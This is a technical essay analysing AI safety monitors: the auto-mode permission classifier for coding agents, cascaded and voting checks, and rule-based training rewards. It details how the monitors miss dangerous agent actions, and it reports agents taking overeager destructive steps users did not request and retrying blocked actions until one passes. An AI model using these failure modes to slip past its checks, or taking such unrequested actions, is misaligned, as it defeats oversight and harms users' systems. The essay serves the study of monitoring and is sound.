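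This calculation does not assume that the stages' errors are independent, because a₂ and m₂ already include the effect of any overlap. For the same reason, these rates do not describe how the second stage would perform alone. The harmless actions that reach it probably look more suspicious than most, so its false alarm rate on all traffic would likely be well below 4.7%.

Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would block 93 dangerous ones and about 8,490 harmless ones. With both stages, the system would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets ten more dangerous actions through but avoids about 8,100 false blocks, which raises the share of blocks that are correct from 1% to 17%.

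### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 30%. The second stage's own miss rate is even less certain, because it let through five or six of the 48 or 49 actions that reached it, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain this, but averaging over repeated runs could produce such a figure. The false alarm rate is much more precise, with an interval from 0.3% to 0.5%.

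The way Anthropic collected the 52 cases may also make the classifier look better than it is. An action entered the set only if an employee refused it or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore lacks dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, so that stage's 6.6% is probably optimistic.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

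Weighing consent takes reasoning, which may be why the second stage accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points of the miss rate. Running that stage several times and taking a vote would probably not help much, since every run would be based on the same ambiguous sentence.

### False blocks over a long session

If each check has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a session with 100 harmless checks has a 33% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996^100). With the first stage alone, such a session would average 8.5 false blocks and be practically certain to have at least one. If false alarms cluster in certain sessions, fewer sessions have any, but the average stays at 0.4 per 100 checks. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

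When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of that action, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. Anthropic found that the agent usually finds one, so a false block typically adds one retry. If a false block ended the session, a third of these long sessions would fail.

Auto mode pauses and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want. If each check on a harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, harmless sessions would hardly ever reach either limit. The chance of false alarms on three particular checks in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and twenty false blocks would take 5,000 checks on average.

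False blocks are unlikely to be independent, though, because a retry often has the same problem as the original action. Suppose each retry of a falsely blocked action has a 50% chance of being blocked again. Then one harmless action in 1,000 leads to three blocks in a row, and about 10% of sessions with 100 harmless actions reach the limit. This fits Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, which explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

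### Repeated attempts at a dangerous action

An agent that retries a dangerous action after a block gives the classifier another chance to miss it. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.83^k. At the other extreme, the classifier gives the same verdict every time, and the chance stays at 17% however many attempts the agent makes.

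The middle column below shows a case between these extremes. The classifier always lets through 15% of dangerous actions, and it misses each of the others 2.4% of the time, independently on each attempt. The miss rate on a first attempt is again 17%.

| Attempts | Independent errors | Mostly fixed verdicts | Fixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 21% | 17% |
| 10 | 84% | 33% | 17% |

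The limit of three consecutive blocks matters most if errors are independent, because it keeps the chance from rising far beyond 43%. When the classifier misreads consent, its errors are probably closer to the fixed case, since the user's messages stay the same between attempts. But an agent that has been refused may propose a different action, which gives the classifier a new decision to make.

In March, auto mode ended a run that reached a limit if there was no user to ask. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limits no longer cap the number of attempts in those runs.

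### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who skipped all approvals, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people review actions.

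A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. They caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

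| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People's misses are close to independent of the classifier's (phi = 0.09), but a person would add almost nothing as a second check because people miss 86% of violations. A system that stopped a command if either the person or the classifier objected would catch 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

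The testers' attention also faded. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The experiment has several limits. The testers worked in a study environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The dangerous command was planted and unrelated to the agent's attempt to do the task, so the study probably included few cases where the user's consent was doubtful, which cause most of the classifier's known misses. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for this experiment, which matter because a reviewer who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limits to fully explain, but it compares the classifier with distracted reviewers,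 and a careful one might do far better.

Anthropic also cites a newer figure, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, as a sign that many click through by reflex. This is weak evidence, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Auto mode also did better in a comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

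### Tests with deliberate attacks

The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

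In a second outside test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The result is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any approval system. If that average covers the same three models, it equals about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

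### A stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report by far the highest miss rate, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Each request had a definite scope, but the environment also contained similar items outside it. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for one ticket when other jobs with nearly the same name belonged to somebody else.

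The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labelled each action by comparing its targets with the list of authorised targets, and a human annotator agreed with 44 of 50 sampled labels. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%).

The tiers account for part of this. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without calling the classifier. The classifier checked the other 91 and missed 64 of them, or 70%. The formula for checks in series applies if the tiers are treated as a first stage that misses 36% of unsafe actions, giving an overall miss rate of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.81.

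The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it judged (32%), compared with 30% of the unsafe ones, so on this test a block was no sign that an action exceeded the user's request. Agents retried some blocked restarts one service at a time, which inflated the number of false alarms, but the classifier clearly had trouble telling safe actions from unsafe ones. The requests were written so that whether an action was safe often depended on who owned a job or file. An agent can look that up, but Anthropic strips the results of such lookups from the classifier's input.

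Auto mode had little effect on how often the agent finished a whole task safely. The rate was 32.8% in auto mode and 29.7% with no approval system, a difference of four tasks.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the study with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
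| Ambiguous requests, classifier only | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |

These rates are lowest where the command itself is visibly dangerous. A command that sends passwords to an unknown website is suspicious whatever the user asked for. The overeager actions are harder to judge because the classifier must also determine what the user agreed to. In the stress test, the facts it needed were often missing from its input.

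The two sources also define danger differently. Ji and colleagues counted any action on an unauthorised item as unsafe, even in test environments where a mistake would do little damage. Anthropic's 52 cases are actions that a person had objected to. The mix of tasks matters too, because 78 of the 115 misses in the stress test came from removing stored files. On the other three kinds of task, the miss rate was 64%.

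Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests use different workloads. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, which rarely happens in ordinary sessions. Their result dates from April 2026. Anthropic has since replaced the classifier's default model with Claude Sonnet 5 and expanded the list of blocked actions to more than forty entries, so neither figure necessarily describes the current version.

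In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the classifier lacks information about a command's effects. They used 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a program that also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program.

If a check sees identical input for both twins, it must block both with the same probability q. Its miss rate is then 1 − q and its false alarm rate is q, so the two add up to 100%. Changing the threshold only moves errors from one kind to the other. The same is true of a second stage or a panel that sees the same input.

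Wu and colleagues ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave a language model a short report of what had changed. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this method, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins with a false block fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On a broader set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both versions used an OpenAI model as the judge, so the 62.7% and 14.8% do not measure auto mode as Anthropic runs it.

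### Repeated Checking with Regeneration

Auto mode turns a false block into a retry. Repeated Checking with Regeneration, a method for text that Watts and Sokol described in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), uses retries more systematically. One model writes a draft, and several checks vote on it. If too few approve, the system discards the draft and the model writes a new one, repeating until a draft passes.

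The simplest version releases a draft only if all k checks approve it. Let p be the share of drafts that are bad, b the chance that a check approves a bad draft (its miss rate), and a the chance that it rejects a good one (its false alarm rate). If the checks are independent, a bad draft passes with probability b^k and a good one with probability (1 − a)^k. In any round, the chances of the two kinds of release are

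bad: p·b^k, and good: (1 − p)(1 − a)^k.

Otherwise the system starts again with a new draft and the same chances. Let r be the probability of a rejection. The total probability that the system eventually releases a bad draft is p·b^k·(1 + r + r² + …) = p·b^k/(1 − r). Since 1 − r is the chance that a round ends in a release, the share of bad outputs among those released is

p·b^k / (p·b^k + (1 − p)(1 − a)^k).

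Each extra check multiplies the odds of a bad output by b/(1 − a). These odds fall as long as the check is more likely to approve a good draft than a bad one, even if most drafts are bad.

In their first experiment, Watts and Sokol gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem and then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 drafts. A single check, also by GPT-4o-mini, approved 20.6% of wrong answers and rejected 27.1% of right ones. With these rates, the formula gives:

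| Checks, all must approve | Bad outputs released | Drafts per release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 31.6% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.5% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.2 |

If every check must approve a draft, a single flag rejects it. Four such checks would reject 72% of good drafts, which would be unworkable for a system that simply blocks. Here, a false alarm only leads to another draft. Auto mode does the opposite and blocks only if both of its stages flag an action, which keeps retries rare but misses more actions that should be blocked.

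The formula also shows the danger of retrying without a limit. If the model writes only bad drafts, p is 1 and every released output is bad, however many checks there are, because the system retries until a bad draft passes them all. With a limit on consecutive rejections, like auto mode's, most of these cases would go to a person.

Watts and Sokol tested a looser rule with six checks, which released a draft if enough of them approved it. They say four approvals were required, but their formula reproduces their predictions only with three. On the mathematics problem, the system wrote 2,405 drafts to release 1,000 answers, and 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 62% without checks. The formula for independent checks had predicted 15.5%. Each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked draft.

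In the second experiment, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to extract it. The bot revealed something about the password in 11 of 50 drafts (22%). With checks, 32 of 1,000 released replies (3.2%) did so. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because only 168 of the 1,137 drafts in the run with checks (14.8%) revealed anything to begin with. The system rejected 136 of those and released the other 32.

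The checks' errors were clearly correlated in this experiment. Each check approved 18.4% of bad drafts on average, so if the errors were independent, about 8% of bad drafts would be approved by at least three of the six checks. The system released 32 of 168, or 19%. Some bad drafts were apparently likely to pass most of the checks, which were repeated calls to the same model. When Watts and Sokol gave each sampled draft its own approval rate, they predicted that 4.2% of released replies would be bad, compared with 2.2% under the simpler formula. The observed rate was 3.2%, halfway between the two predictions.

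This difference grows when a developer wants very low failure rates. For the bot, reducing failures to one bad output in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked reply under the simple formula, and about 160 times as much under the estimate with separate approval rates. Neither figure is reliable, since both are extrapolated from 50 drafts.

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as cost rises, but only if the draft that the checks approve most often is good. Suppose 1% of drafts are bad in a way that no check notices, and the rest are good. Each check approves good drafts 95% of the time. With one check, 1.05% of released outputs are bad. With twenty checks that must all approve, the share rises to 2.7%, because the extra checks reject only good drafts.

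## Choosing which check to run next and when to stop

Auto mode always runs its checks in the same order. A system could instead decide after each answer whether another check is worth running and, if so, which one. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) work out the best way to do this in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*. They use "circuit" to mean any procedure that runs one or more language model classifiers and combines their answers. Examples include majority votes, cascades, and routing, which picks one check for each text.

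Running checks one at a time never gives a worse trade-off between error and cost than running several at once, because a circuit can always run the same checks in sequence and use the answers only once it has them all. This takes longer, but Khalaf and colleagues don't include waiting time in the cost.

### State, action and cost

The state of a circuit is the list of checks it has run on a text, with their answers. In each state it can stop and give the likelier verdict, or run one of the remaining checks. Let q(s) be the probability that the text is a violation, given its wording and the answers in state s. If the circuit stops, its chance of error is

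e(s) = min(q(s), 1 − q(s)).

Running check i costs c_i, and a price λ converts this cost into the same units as error. If λ·c_i is 0.01, check i is worth running only if it lowers the chance of error by more than one percentage point. Let V(s) be the lowest total of error and further cost that any plan can achieve from state s. Then

V(s) = min{ e(s), min over i of [ λ·c_i + P(yes)·V(s, i = yes) + P(no)·V(s, i = no) ] }.

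This is a Bellman equation, which gives the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it. A computer solves it backwards, starting from the states in which every check has run and the only option is to stop. Each check has either not run, returned yes or returned no, so n checks have 3^n states. Eight checks have 6,561 states, but twenty have about 3.5 billion, so the method only suits small pools.

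### Two checks worked by hand

Suppose check A is right 80% of the time and check B 95% of the time, on both violations and harmless texts, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that running A is as undesirable as adding one percentage point to the chance of error, and running B is as undesirable as adding five. Based on its wording alone, a text has a 20% chance of being a violation.

If A flags the text, the chance of a violation rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 50%. Stopping would then mean a 50% chance of error. Running B lowers the chance of error to 5% and adds 5 points, for a total of 10, so B is worth running. If A clears the text, the chance of a violation falls to 0.04/0.68 = 5.9%. B would lower the chance of error only to 5% and again add 5 points, so stopping is better. A flags 32% of such texts, so the plan that starts with A totals 1 + 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 5.9 = 8.2 points.

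| Plan | Error | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| A only | 20% | 1 | 21 |
| B only | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| Both, always | 5% | 6 | 11 |
| A, then B if A flags | 5.6% | 2.6 | 8.2 |

The best plan is a cascade like auto mode's. Check A is useless alone, because even a text it flags has at most a 50% chance of being a violation, but in the cascade it avoids running B on 68% of texts.

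The best plan depends on how likely a violation seems from the text's wording. If the chance is only 2%, neither check is worth running. At 50%, it is best to run B alone, because B would have to run whatever A's result was.

The possible savings are smaller when the checks cover different rules. Under the any-flag rule, a system can stop at the first flag, but a harmless text usually gets no flags, so the system has to run all twenty checks. Most of the savings would have to come from skipping checks that are very unlikely to matter, such as a medical check on a text about football scores.

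### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

The equation of Khalaf and colleagues counts every error equally. In the example, the cheapest plan flags only 1% of harmless texts but misses 24% of violations. An operator who cares more about misses can replace e(s) with the expected harm of the better verdict,

min( c_miss·q(s), c_FA·(1 − q(s)) ),

and leave the rest of the equation as it is. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best plans for the same two checks are quite different:

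| Chance of a violation before any check | Errors equally bad | Miss ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Allow without a check | Run A; if it flags, B decides |
| 20% | Run A; if it flags, B decides | Run B only |
| 50% | Run B only | Run A; block if it flags, otherwise B decides |

If A clears the 20% text, the remaining 5.9% chance of a violation now counts as 59 points instead of 5.9, so B is worth running. B would then run regardless of A's result, so running A wastes money. For the 50% text, the cascade reverses. A flag from A is now enough to block the text, and B runs only if A clears it, as under an any-flag rule.

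Khalaf and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a circuit's accuracy on violations and on harmless texts, and choose λ to maximise it. This gives rare violations more weight in deciding how much checking to do, but the circuit itself still weights a miss and a false alarm equally.

Two ways of checking claims can have similar accuracy but miss different shares of the unsupported ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cascade in which Jev judged the claims it was confident about and Astra, a more expensive model, judged the rest. The cascade cost a third as much as Astra alone and had similar balanced accuracy (74.1% versus 73.8%). But it accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random gave about the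 same balanced accuracy, so Jev's confidence was of little use in choosing which claims to check again.

A stopping rule based on confidence also needs separate limits for the two verdicts. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits that stop once either verdict reaches a chosen probability. If that threshold is 99% and one text in 1,000 is a violation, the probability of "harmless" starts at 99.9%, so the rule would allow every text without running a check.

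An operator could instead allow a text once its chance of being a violation is below 1 in 5,000, and block it once the chance is above 99%. If each check is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 9 and each clearance divides them by 9. One clearance would be enough to allow the text, but blocking it would take six more flags than clearances.

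Li and colleagues prove that when the permitted error is very small, a circuit needs only two checks to come close to the lowest possible cost, however many are available. One is suited to confirming violations and the other to confirming that a text is harmless. For example, a check that catches 60% of violations with a 1% false alarm rate multiplies the odds of a violation by 60 when it flags a text. A check that catches 99% with a 40% false alarm rate divides those odds by 60 when it clears a text. The circuit uses the first check while the evidence points to a violation and the second while the evidence suggests the text is harmless.

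### The accuracy ceiling and the value of another check

If compute were unlimited, the best circuit would run every check. Its error would be the average of min(q, 1 − q) over every combination of answers the checks can give. No vote, weighted sum or cascade built from the same checks can do better, so Khalaf and colleagues treat the resulting accuracy as the pool's ceiling. In the example with the 20% text, the ceiling is 95%. B reaches it alone because A's answer is never strong enough to overrule B's.

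Only new information can raise the ceiling. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding a check lowers the remaining error by at most

√(I/2),

where I is the mutual information between the new check's answer and the correct label, given the text and all the other answers. It is measured here with natural logarithms. An exact copy of another check therefore adds nothing, however accurate it is, while a much less accurate check can help if it errs on different texts.

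The formula gives an upper limit, which can be close to the real gain or far above it. For a text with a 50% chance of being a violation and a first check that is right 80% of the time, I is 0.19. The limit is 31 points, and the error falls by 30, from 50% to 20%. For the text with a 20% chance of being a violation, the same check has a limit of 25 points but does not lower the error at all.

The researchers used this idea to build pools, starting with a cheap check and then repeatedly adding the one that provided the most new information. On the four tasks they show, two or three checks did as well as the full pool at any given cost. Adding the most accurate or the cheapest checks first worked less well. Turkmen and colleagues chose voting panels using a similar measure.

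### Scaling laws

How quickly does error fall as an operator spends more? To answer this, Khalaf and colleagues assume that a circuit can call each check as often as it likes, with fresh random errors each time, and that every check is right at least half of the time on every text. If a check is right on a given text with probability a, each call adds on average

(2a − 1)·ln(a/(1 − a))

to the log-odds of the correct verdict. Dividing this by the cost of a call gives the check's information rate. With I now standing for the highest rate in the pool and C for the expected cost, the error on that text eventually falls roughly as e^(−I·C). The best circuit spends nearly all its money on the check with the highest rate.

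| Accuracy on the text | Evidence per call | Calls needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.081 | 28 |
| 55% | 0.020 | 115 |

Hard texts use most of the calls. If the check is 80% accurate on half of the texts and 60% accurate on the other half, cutting the error rate tenfold takes an average of 15.6 calls per text, and 91% of those calls go to the harder half.

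The average error can stop falling exponentially with the amount of checking, C, if every check is close to guessing on enough texts. Suppose the share of texts with an information rate below r shrinks like r^α as r approaches zero. The average error still falls exponentially if α is above 1, but it falls only as a power of C, C^(−α/(1 − α)), if α is below 1.

An α below 1 can easily arise. For example, the best check's accuracy a on a text might be equally likely to take any value from 50% to 100%. When a is near 50%, the evidence per call is about 8(a − ½)², so the share of texts with a rate below r shrinks in proportion to √r as r approaches zero. α is therefore ½ and the error is proportional to 1/C, so halving the error requires doubling C.

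Real pools can do worse than this, because some checks are wrong more than half the time on some texts. In the experiments, when most of the recorded calls on a text were wrong, further calls to the same pool tended to reinforce the mistake. More calls cannot fix such errors, just as a large panel still settled on wrong answers to the trap items.

### Independent given the text

Khalaf and colleagues assume that checks are independent given the prompt, meaning the particular text they judge. This assumption is compatible with the evidence that models make mistakes on the same items. In the example with trap items, the judges erred independently on any given item, but their errors were correlated across the full set of items because the same items were hard for all of them.

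To test the assumption, the researchers ran eight checks 100 times each on 20 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Correlations between pairs of checks were between −0.10 and 0.15 for answers to the same prompt, but as high as 0.69 across prompts. A test for dependence among all eight checks was positive on one of the 20 prompts, the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level.

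This result is not surprising, because separate calls to separate models have no obvious way to influence each other. It also doesn't justify multiplying the checks' average error rates, which requires the much stronger assumption that the checks are independent given only the true label. Li and colleagues make this assumption, and the two-check example above also uses it. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two prompts to the same model family usually violate it.

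In practice, each check's exact chance of a "yes" on a new text is unknown, so the circuit has to estimate it from the answers so far. The fitted model of Khalaf and colleagues assigns each text to one of up to eight hidden types. Suppose a text is equally likely to belong to a type that checks flag 95% of the time or one that they flag 30% of the time. If the first check clears the text, the probability that it is the second type rises to 93%, and the chance that the next check flags it falls from 62.5% to 34%. Updating the estimates this way lets the circuit account for correlated errors. On six of the seven tasks, the correlations implied by the fitted model were within 4% of the measured ones on average.

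Independence given the text would fail if one check could read another's verdict, or if a model wrote its answers to several questions one after another. It would also fail if two checks read the same randomly generated summary, because an omission in the summary would mislead both. If a model is set to always give its most likely answer, its repeated answers are identical, so calling it again adds no information.

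### Results on seven tasks

The seven tasks were safety classification on BeaverTails, judging AI agents' planned tool calls, reasoning questions, a mixed set of decision questions, medical grading, human preferences between responses, and detecting causal claims in political text. For each task, Khalaf and colleagues trained a small network on labelled texts and the checks' recorded answers. The network takes a numerical summary of a text and estimates the correct label and each check's likely answer. They then used the Bellman equation to find a circuit for each new text.

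They compared the circuits with majority voting, individual models, three routers (including RouteLLM), four cascade methods (including FrugalGPT), and a method that samples one model until its answers agree. The circuits were more accurate than the routers and cascades at nearly all budgets, and they beat every individual model. On BeaverTails, the cheapest of seven models gave the most information per unit of cost. The circuit used it on most texts and used the expensive models only at the highest budgets.

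Some of this advantage may come from the network rather than the order of the checks. The network learns the task from labelled examples and can classify a text before any check runs, which a plain majority vote or an individual model cannot do.

On texts where every recorded call was right, the circuits made 38% to 86% fewer calls than majority voting, and on four tasks their accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of majority voting. These are the easiest possible texts, and an operator can't identify them in advance, so the savings on ordinary traffic would be different.

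Khalaf and colleagues also report that the circuits use highly correlated models when those models are fairly accurate (75% to 80%) and less correlated ones when they are weaker (63% to 66%). Their explanation is that extra calls to similar models cancel random noise, while correcting a systematic error requires a model that makes different errors. This makes sense, but they illustrate it with only two example circuits. Accurate models also tend to have correlated errors, so the circuits may use correlated models only because those models are accurate.

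### A probe and a text classifier at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a two-stage design to screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it combines two very different checks. One is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude as it writes. Claude produces these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can run on everything. If its score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is a weighted sum of the two logits,

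0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

An ordinary cascade would discard the probe's score at this point, but this one combines it with the classifier's score. A probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of −3 give a combined score of 0.85, so a high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that favours "harmless". Combining the two helps because their scores are less correlated than those of two text classifiers.

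The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed about one fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that reads every exchange, and one eighth as much as a two-stage system without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

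Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. On these two measures, the probe's main advantage was therefore that it needed little compute.

### How many stages are worth having

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five sets of questions. Cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

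Escalation helps only if the first model is wrong and a later one is right. A low confidence score is therefore not enough, because it may mean that the question is hard for every model. For two models, Bouchard proves that the gain over escalating the same share of questions at random, averaged over all possible shares, is

p₁(1 − p₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of the two models. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence ranks the second model's right answers above its wrong ones. Suppose the models are right 70% and 80% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence ranks the second model's answers no better than chance (AUROC₂ = 0.5), the gain is 6.3 points. If AUROC₂ is 0.75, the gain falls to 2.3 points.

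In simulations with very good confidence scores, a third model raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five sets. The gain disappeared when the scores mostly reflected difficulty that the models shared.

### Escalation with a guarantee

A cascade can also come with a statistical guarantee about the verdicts it accepts. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi start with a cheap judge, escalate to a stronger one if its confidence is below a threshold, and abstain if no judge is confident enough. They set the thresholds using human-labelled items. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step, each time calculating an upper confidence limit on how often accepted verdicts disagree with human labels. They stop before this limit exceeds the target.

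If the target is at most 10% disagreement with 90% confidence, a threshold passes if it accepts 22 items with no disagreements, because 0.9^22 is just under 10%. A target of at most 0.1% disagreement at the same confidence would require 2,302 accepted items with no disagreements.

On a set of summaries, the method reached its target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, while judging 55.7% of the items. A simpler method picked the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the labelled items. It succeeded in 47.5% of trials, because a threshold that just meets the target on one sample often misses it on the next.

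This guarantee is about overall agreement. When violations are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have high agreement. A useful guarantee for oversight would have to limit the miss rate, and establishing one requires labelled violations. To show with 90% confidence that a cascade misses at most 1% of violations, a developer would need to run it on 230 labelled violations without a miss.

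*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an error limit among the stages. Each question gets its answer from at most one stage, so the stages' error rates, measured as shares of all questions, sum to the total error rate. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the total. The developer tests each stage against its share of the limit on separate data, so if the cascade fails, the tests show which stage is at fault. In the main comparison, the limit was 45% wrong answers, which is far too loose for a safety monitor. The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the test data, and an attacker can deliberately make them differ.

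## Checks added up into a training reward

A monitor that wrongly approves a reply lets that one reply through, but when the same check supplies a training reward, a wrong approval also makes similar replies more likely in future. Methods such as GRPO reinforce replies that score above the average for their prompt. A combination rule that works well for blocking replies can therefore be a poor reward.

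### Sparrow and Rule Based Rewards

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), was an early design with many rules. Its developers broke their goals for the chatbot into detailed rules and used human judgments to train a reward model that detects violations of a given rule. After training, Sparrow broke its rules 8% of the time when people tried to make it do so.

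Sparrow needed more than 14,000 conversations with human labels. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model do most of the judging instead, and labelled only 518 replies by hand. They wrote yes/no statements about a reply, which they call propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology." A grader model answers yes or no, and the software reads the probability of "yes" from the verdict token. The total reward is

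R_total = R_ordinary + Σ w_i·φ_i,

where R_ordinary comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is a feature such as the probability of proposition i, and w_i is its weight.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and the grader checks four propositions for three possible replies:

| | Weight | Plain refusal | Preachy refusal | Harmful answer |
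|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Refuses | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Criticises the user | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Complies | −3.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.30 | 0.58 | −2.87 |
| Ordinary reward | | 0.50 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Total reward | | 2.80 | 1.98 | −0.87 |

The ordinary reward alone would favour the harmful answer, but the weighted sum reverses the ranking. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic replies whose correct ranking they knew. For each pair, the penalty is max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), which is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 higher. Here the plain refusal scores only 0.82 higher than the preachy one, so the penalty is 0.18, and fitting would make the weight for criticising the user more negative.

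Some features are products of several checks. An ideal refusal has to refuse, avoid criticism and not comply, so the plain refusal scores 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.91 on this feature, and the preachy one scores 0.10. The reward is therefore a weighted sum that includes a soft "all must hold" rule.

Human evaluators compared three models:

| Safety training | Free of disallowed content | Did not refuse harmless requests | F1 |
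|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
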